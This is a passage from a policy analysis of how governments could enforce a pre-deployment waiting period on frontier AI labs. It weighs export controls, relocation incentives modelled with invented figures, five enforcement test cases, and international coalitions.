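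A chip designer might instead try to escape export controls by moving abroad. In *The Global Compute Cartel*, investor Karim Al Mansour compares this to treaty shopping, in which companies set up in a country such as the Netherlands so that its investment treaties protect them. Al Mansour argues that moving wouldn't work for chips because export controls depend on where technology came from, while investment treaties usually depend on where a company is incorporated. If Nvidia moved its headquarters to Zurich, its existing designs would still be American technology, and its engineers and TSMC would still depend on American software and machines.

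Under present rules, a chip designer could leave the United States, but its chips would largely stay under American control, because the foreign direct product rule covers advanced chips wherever they go. Sending the designs to Zurich would itself be an export, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security could require a licence. To avoid the controls, the designer would have to start again with non-American software and find a factory with no important American equipment. Currently, no factory that can make frontier chips is free of such equipment.

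### Whether each use weakens the next

Critics of extraterritorial controls often argue that each use makes the next one less effective, because other countries learn to defend themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that US chip policy has changed so often that American allies should be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control, and should spread their digital infrastructure among countries they trust.

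China had no blocking rules before 2021, but by late 2025 it could make the United States suspend a new export control within six weeks. Banks can also settle trades in yuan, which are harder for American officials to see, according to Fortune (2026). Fudan University suggests that a complete cutoff of chip sales could speed up the development of substitutes, while limited sales might keep a rival's chipmakers behind.

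But companies and governments still obey American rules in cases where the argument predicts they would have stopped. The United States has used financial sanctions for decades, yet India refused a cargo of sanctioned Russian gas in May 2026. Chinese banks were reportedly advised to be careful even while a blocking order forbade them to comply with American rules.

The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Using a tool repeatedly against one large country does seem to weaken it there, because that country has the resources to build alternatives and expects to need them. Other countries may resent the controls but not find it worthwhile to replace American technology. Canada would probably not build its own chip industry because the United States withheld chips from a single lab that had broken a waiting period, but it might if the United States withheld them from every country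 without a comparable law, particularly if the requirements kept changing.

India's refusal also suggests a limit to deterrence. Steptoe notes that gas cargoes are riskier to buy than crude oil because they are harder to disguise. A laboratory's internal use of an unreleased model is much easier to hide than a gas tanker, so fear of American penalties would probably produce less obedience there, even if the threat were recent.

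### Rules that other states want too

Most American chip controls are openly competitive, so the countries they target have an obvious reason to resist. A waiting period would restrict American labs first, and it would be meant to avoid dangers that other governments also fear. Two aviation cases help show how much these differences affect resistance.

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. Airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. India failed in January 2014, hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. Mexico failed in 2021 and got its rating back in 2023. Both governments complained but fixed the problem instead of retaliating. The standards came from a United Nations agency they belonged to, and they wanted safe airlines anyway.

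The EU met far more resistance in 2012, when it required foreign airlines to pay for their carbon emissions. Governments everywhere said they wanted to limit climate change, but the charge covered an entire flight from Los Angeles to London, including the part over America, and other countries had not agreed to it. China and India told their airlines not to take part, and Congress let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents that November, before the first payments were due.

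Countries that share a rule's purpose probably resist it less when they have agreed on the standard and gain from meeting it themselves. An American waiting period would meet neither condition at first. China might also suspect that the waiting period was really meant to protect the American lead, especially if the United States enforced it with the chip controls it already uses to protect that lead.

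Debevoise's analysis of China's blocking orders separates three Chinese concerns, which suggest what a safety rule would have to avoid: discrimination against Chinese companies, violations of sovereignty and the transfer of data abroad. Applying the same waiting period to everyone would address only the first. The EU's subsidy law is not formally aimed at China, yet Beijing blocked the Nuctech investigation and objected to how much information the EU demanded. Debevoise advises companies to keep raw data inside China where they can. A waiting period could allow for this by letting each country's own inspectors examine the logs and send only their findings abroad. The United States would then have to trust Chinese inspectors to report a Chinese lab that had not waited.

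## Five test cases that combine the tools

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe the interaction between a government and a company it regulates as a game in three steps. The government first regulates conduct on its own territory, which is easier to police than conduct abroad. The company then adapts its product, withdraws from the market, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still hoping to sell in the first one. If the company evades the rule, the government either accepts the evasion or extends the rule across the border, and the company can respond again.

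Google Books is an example of evasion that worked. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and showed snippets to readers in Europe. Because the copying took place in America, Google avoided liability for it under European law. Microsoft succeeded only briefly. A court ruled that the company did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI, but Congress responded with the CLOUD Act, which extended such demands to data stored abroad.

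Within one country, the game can end with no regulation, with companies complying, with some complying while others evade the rules, or with companies leaving the market. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to follow them. A state that can credibly follow companies can therefore keep them in place even if it never does so.

When several governments regulate, a company can share its gains from evasion with the country it moves to, through jobs and exports, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules light. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland's treatment of technology companies as an example. Worldwide, the result may be different local rules side by side, an agreed common standard, one state's rules spreading everywhere, or fragmentation, with each state insisting on its own rules whatever the consequences. The outcome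 depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different versions of a product. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and won't let others set the rules.

Their game assumes that a company that moves still wants its old customers, so the game doesn't cover a lab that only does research. They also expected the chip shortage to ease and data to become the main bottleneck, which would weaken any rule enforced through chips. That hasn't happened yet. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reported in late November that demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeded supply.

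### When moving pays

A company gains by moving only if this condition holds:

cost of the rule > cost of moving + (chance of enforcement × loss if the state enforces)

The loss includes the chips the state can withhold, the customers it can cut off and the damage from fines and prosecutions. The chance of enforcement is the chance that officials discover the breach multiplied by the chance that they then act. If each is about 45%, the chance of enforcement is only about 20%.

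The following figures are invented. A San Francisco lab expects to finish one much stronger model a year for three years. A 60-day wait for each model would cost it $2 billion, or $6 billion in total. Moving the whole company to Toronto would cost $4 billion. If the United States enforced the rule, the lab would lose $20 billion: $8 billion from missing chips, $9 billion in profit from American customers and $3 billion in legal penalties.

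With a 20% chance of enforcement, the expected loss is $4 billion. Moving the company would therefore cost $8 billion to save $6 billion, so the lab stays. But if it could send only the restricted computing abroad for $0.2 billion, the total cost, including the expected loss, would be $4.2 billion. The lab would do that, and the state would lose control of the research even though the company stayed.

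Moving the whole company stops being worthwhile once the chance of enforcement exceeds 10%, because the lab would save $2 billion after moving costs but risk losing $20 billion. For moving only the computing, the threshold is 29%. The table gives the thresholds for other waits, assuming that the cost of waiting rises in proportion to its length.

| Length of each wait | Cost over three years | Moving the company pays if enforcement is less likely than | Moving only the computing pays if enforcement is less likely than |
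|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $1.4bn | Never pays | 6% |
| 60 days | $6bn | 10% | 29% |
| 90 days | $9bn | 25% | 44% |
| 180 days | $18bn | 70% | 89% |

A government with weak enforcement might achieve longer delays in practice with a 14-day rule than with a 180-day one. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Each extension would make evasion more attractive, so the agency would need better enforcement before it used that power.

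How hard it is to move depends heavily on the business. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether companies that sold digital tokens to the public turned to Europe after American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017. Those sales were global and mobile by design, so moving them may have been very easy. A lab in the middle of a large training run would find it extremely hard to move, but one that needs a few thousand rented chips for experiments is closer to the token sellers.

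The condition also equates the cost of waiting with lost profit, which may greatly understate it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A founder who believed that the first lab to automate AI research would win nearly everything might value 60 days at hundreds of billions of dollars. No realistic fine would deter that founder, though a prison sentence might.

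### The five cases

No government has enacted any of the rules these five cases describe. The first four assume that Congress has passed a law requiring a 60-day waiting period. The law binds US persons everywhere, lets officials refuse chips to developers that ignore the wait, and bars those developers from the American market. These cases also assume that the EU has made the same wait a condition of sale. In the fifth case, only Britain or California has such a rule.

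| Case | First tool to use | What it takes to detect a breach | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A US lab moves to Canada but keeps its American cloud services | Authority over the American cloud company | Cloud records, and someone who knows what the jobs were for | Work on chips that non-American companies already own |
| 2. American founders start a small lab abroad on rented chips | Authority over the founders as US citizens | An informant, in most cases | Foreign colleagues, and the methods they have learned |
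| 3. A foreign lab with non-US chips sells in Europe | The EU's condition on sales | Complete records from the lab, and inspectors to check them | The lab's research, if it gives up European sales |
| 4. The same lab sells nothing and only does research | None that works within 60 days | A source inside the lab | Nearly everything |
| 5. Britain or California regulates alone | Authority over work on its own territory | Company records and whistleblowers | Work that a company shifts to an office elsewhere |

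A lab that moves to Toronto but keeps renting servers from Amazon is still mostly within reach of US regulation. If the servers are in Virginia, the restricted work still happens in the United States, so the rule applies as usual. If they are in Quebec, officials can order Amazon, as an American company, to stop serving the lab. That order could take effect within days, while a refusal to ship new chips would take longer to affect the lab. Redwood Research's argument that labs can't leave is strongest in this case.

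Detecting the breach would be harder than punishing it. Amazon would know how many chips the lab used and when, but probably not what for. But the lab would still employ hundreds of Americans, any of whom could report the breach. The lab's best way to escape enforcement would be to replace Amazon gradually with a Canadian or Norwegian operator. The US government would then have to threaten that operator's future chip supply, so it would do better to act early.

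The founders of a small lab have no American company for officials to shut down, and they may rent computing power from an operator with no American owners. Prosecutors can threaten the founders themselves, but they would face the same difficulties with extradition and evidence as in the case of the ten Americans in Toronto.

Chip suppliers may make such a lab easier to find. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also require neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has given no start date. The tool covers 100,000 chips (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool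 Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026), fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. The Voltgrid article cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the tool can locate chips to within about 20 miles at best.

A location estimate accurate to twenty miles can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from Johor. American officials can demand records from Nvidia, so with the customer lists they could learn that a new lab was renting 2,000 chips in Norway, but not what the lab was computing.

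If the founders rented chips in the Gulf instead, the Commerce Department could still make the waiting period a condition of the data centre's export licence and hold the operator to it. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries. One of them, Country Group D:4, includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

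A small lab is also less urgent, because it will need many more chips to build a model that the rule covers, and that will make it much easier to notice. The exception would be a lab that found a much more efficient algorithm and caught up with a few thousand chips.

### A foreign lab, with and without customers

Suppose a lab in Shenzhen trains its models on Huawei chips, employs no Americans and sells to companies in Germany. The United States has little to withhold from the lab, but the EU can refuse to admit its models until the lab proves that it waited. The lab must then decide whether selling in Europe is worth the delay.

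The lab could also try to keep its European customers by hiding that it sells them AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways round the EU AI Act, notes that the Act can apply to AI abroad when its output is used in the EU. It adds that putting a person between the AI and the customer makes it less clear whose output it is. Consultants in Shenzhen, for example, could use the model to write reports and email them to Frankfurt under their own names. The Act's explanatory text includes preventing circumvention as an aim, but a sales condition would need to cover such arrangements in its main provisions.

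The EU would also depend heavily on what the lab chose to tell it, and even developers that cooperate with the AI Office leave things out. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain why. A waiting period would need a much clearer trigger. Beijing could also forbid the lab to cooperate, as it did in the Nuctech case, and the research would continue.

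If the same lab stops selling, the EU can no longer pressure it by refusing market access, which was the EU's only leverage. The lab also has no American staff to prosecute and no Nvidia chips to lose. In the relocation condition, both the cost of moving and the expected loss are close to zero, so the lab would gain by ignoring even a rule that costs very little to follow.

Outsiders can still make its chips scarcer. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Another of the three, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron. Such companies would need American permission to service restricted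 machines in China, which an earlier version of the bill would have banned outright.

Only its own government can enforce a waiting period on a lab like this one. The MATCH Act could reduce how many chips Huawei makes in 2028 or 2029, but it would not stop the lab from skipping the wait next month. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power lines, but finding out how the lab used an unreleased model would require a source inside the lab.

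### Britain and California

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British inspectors could visit the offices of a frontier developer, which almost no other government outside the United States and China can do. But its parent company, Google, also has laboratories in California. Google could avoid a British waiting period without relocating anyone, by handing the restricted work to colleagues in Mountain View the same afternoon at almost no expense.

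Britain could respond by requiring the whole group to follow the rule if it wants to sell in Britain. But Britain is a small part of the market for most frontier developers, and they would lose more from a long delay than from leaving the British market. Britain also has no real equivalent of American chip controls. The Cambridge company Arm designs the general-purpose processors that sit beside Nvidia's AI chips in many servers, but cutting Nvidia off from those designs would probably do more damage to Arm than to AI research.

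*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, argues that Britain can set strict standards without driving innovation offshore by building on what companies already do. A 14-day wait would fit that advice, since Anthropic has adopted one, but a 60-day wait would go well beyond it. The study also recommends a regulator that can enforce its rules and update them. Britain could therefore start with 14 days and lengthen the wait as other countries joined.

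California is in a stronger position because so many researchers live there. A state law could cover an engineer in San Francisco even if the chips are in Texas. To escape the law, a company would have to move its engineers as well as its computing, and many engineers wouldn't want to go. But a company with an office in Seattle could give the work to staff there, leaving California with only its power over sales.

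Congress could take even that away by overriding state law. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Under such a law, California could require 90 days where federal law required 60. The federal rule would also apply in Texas, so a company that moved there from California would save 30 days of waiting, instead of the 90 it would save without a federal rule.

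### What each government can do alone

Only the United States has a strong version of all three tools. It can also pressure the country a lab moves to. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to lower a country's status in the American export-control system if its government tolerates evasion of the chip controls, and to put the companies involved on the Entity List. The Bureau wrote those threats with China in mind, but a future rule could use them against a country that sheltered a lab from a waiting period.

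The weak point is that Washington might not keep using these powers, given how often its chip policy has changed. Congress is trying to make part of that policy harder to change. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, the last of the three bills, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A waiting period would need similar protection from a president who disliked it.

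The EU's main power is over sales in its market. Europe also makes the most important machine in the chip industry, but the Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses its export. Member states also control most criminal law, so a rule binding EU citizens in Toronto would need separate laws in 27 countries. The EU has few frontier developers, so it would mostly be regulating companies whose researchers and data centres are elsewhere.

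China has strong powers over people and company sales, where the EU is weak. It can stop researchers from travelling, and in the Manus case it reversed a sale between two foreign companies. Its rare-earth controls also give it some influence over foreign chipmakers. Market access would give it little influence over American labs that don't sell in China. But it could impose a waiting period on the Shenzhen lab, which neither the United States nor the EU can do.

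A mid-sized state such as Canada has a small market and depends on others for chips. It matters more as a place a lab might move to than as a regulator, because if it had its own waiting period, a lab could not avoid the wait by moving there. But Canada could gain jobs and tax revenue by taking the lab in, the temptation Lancieri and colleagues describe in Ireland.

### What a coalition would add

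Suppose the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all adopted the same waiting period, with criminal penalties. A lab that moved from one member to another would face the same wait, so the cost on the left side of the relocation condition would no longer be a reason to move. Extradition would also be easier. Cloud records from Quebec and Norway would still come from different governments, with Norway outside the coalition, and the coalition would need to keep recruiting likely host countries.

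A coalition could also make outsiders that want to sell to it wait longer. In the earlier invented example of market access, a lab would accept a wait of up to 180 days rather than withdraw if the coalition's members together provided 60% of its profit.

Members would need a reason to join and to stay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part in a shared scheme for regulating frontier developers. This is close to a comparable-law condition, but the members would write the standard together, which should reduce resentment. The MATCH Act is more forceful and gives partners 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line. That is probably too short for a parliament to pass a waiting period from scratch, but some deadline would make it harder for a government to stay out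 while it waited to see which labs might move there.

Lancieri and colleagues think limited blocs like this are more likely than worldwide agreement. They expect the United States and Europe to align some of their rules, partly to make isolation costlier for China. The Shenzhen lab that sells nothing would remain outside such a bloc. They think including China would take something like a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity, which they did not see in 2025.

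Amodei welcomes some steps the White House has since taken towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. The hotline would give the two governments a way to discuss what their labs are doing, though it would not restrict anyone's research.

Lifland wants the United States to go much further by pausing AI research to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. It would risk losing part of that lead before China had agreed to anything, and Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A 60-day waiting period would put less of that lead at risk but send a weaker signal, and Chinese officials would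 reasonably ask whether American labs were obeying it on their chips in Malaysia.
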